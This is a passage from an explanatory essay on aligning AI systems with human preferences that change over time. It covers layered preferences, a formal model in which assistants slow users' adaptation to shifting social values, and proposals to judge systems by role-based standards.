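Coherence helps in a different way. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Diana's wish to stay on the sofa is a short-term want, and exercise may serve goals she has had all along. Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories is probably part of seeing himself as a reasonable person. A system that recorded these layers could treat the two cases differently even if the ratings were identical. This works only if some layers stay fixed while others change, which is also true of the methods for small interventions in the article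 on Ljubljana.

The remaining conditions are harder to use. Reflective endorsement depends on who reflects, and both Bobs may endorse their own views after careful thought. A limit on manipulation requires a definition of manipulation, which is much of what the designer was trying to find. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. A system that keeps asking Diana whether she endorses her progress therefore influences her answer.

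### When society's values move too

A system that avoids changing anyone can still do harm if the world changes around its users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this with a population in which each person has an AI assistant. A person's values are a point V, and the assistant's picture of them is a point M. The values that would serve her best in current conditions are a point E, which can move. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the rules are:

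M(next) = (1 − λ) · M + λ · V

V(next) = V + α · (M − V) + w · (E − V)

λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her, α is how strongly it pulls her back towards that picture, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. If E moves at a steady speed v, these rules imply that in the long run she trails behind it by:

lag = (v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, she trails by 0.1. With an assistant that pulls at 0.2 and updates at 0.05, she trails by 0.5, five times as far. The assistant holds her back only because its picture of her is out of date, since it has no goal of its own in this model. Faster updating reduces the extra lag but can't eliminate it as long as the assistant pulls at all.

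She may not notice, because in the model she uses the assistant more as its picture of her values gets closer to her current values, whether or not either fits the world. The paper calls this a trust trap, because the person and the system confirm each other's views while both become outdated.

The model supports updating the assistant's picture of its user, but it can't show that the later values are better. E serves as a privileged self because the modellers stipulate that it is the best set of values for the conditions and score everyone by their distance from it. If Bob's whole society took up conspiracy theories and made life hard for sceptics, E would move towards belief, and the model would score the sceptical Bob as badly adapted. The paper makes no ethical claim for its measure of utility and acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

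### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target. They accept that learning a reward from people's choices can work for narrow tasks, but argue that preferences change too much with time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They want such a system to meet the standards of a good assistant, and more specialised systems to meet the standards of their own roles. In their view, everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

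This deals naturally with Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's job includes nudging tired clients, and Diana presumably knew that when she signed up. A news service's job doesn't include making its readers believe falsehoods, even if they later enjoy them. These roles supply information that the ratings lack, and a designer can learn it without guessing which self is the true one. A role can also settle how to treat a client who changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for a burger. Whether it should refuse might depend on whether she hired it as a waiter or a dietitian.

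Roles give less guidance where people disagree about what the job is. Some listeners want a music service to play what they like, and others want it to broaden their tastes. The service could let each listener choose between these roles, as long as she understood that the second might change what she likes. A public standard would be harder to set, because the people negotiating it would include some whose preferences existing services had already changed. Converted Bob would be one of them, and he would argue that a good news service shows people what other services are hiding.
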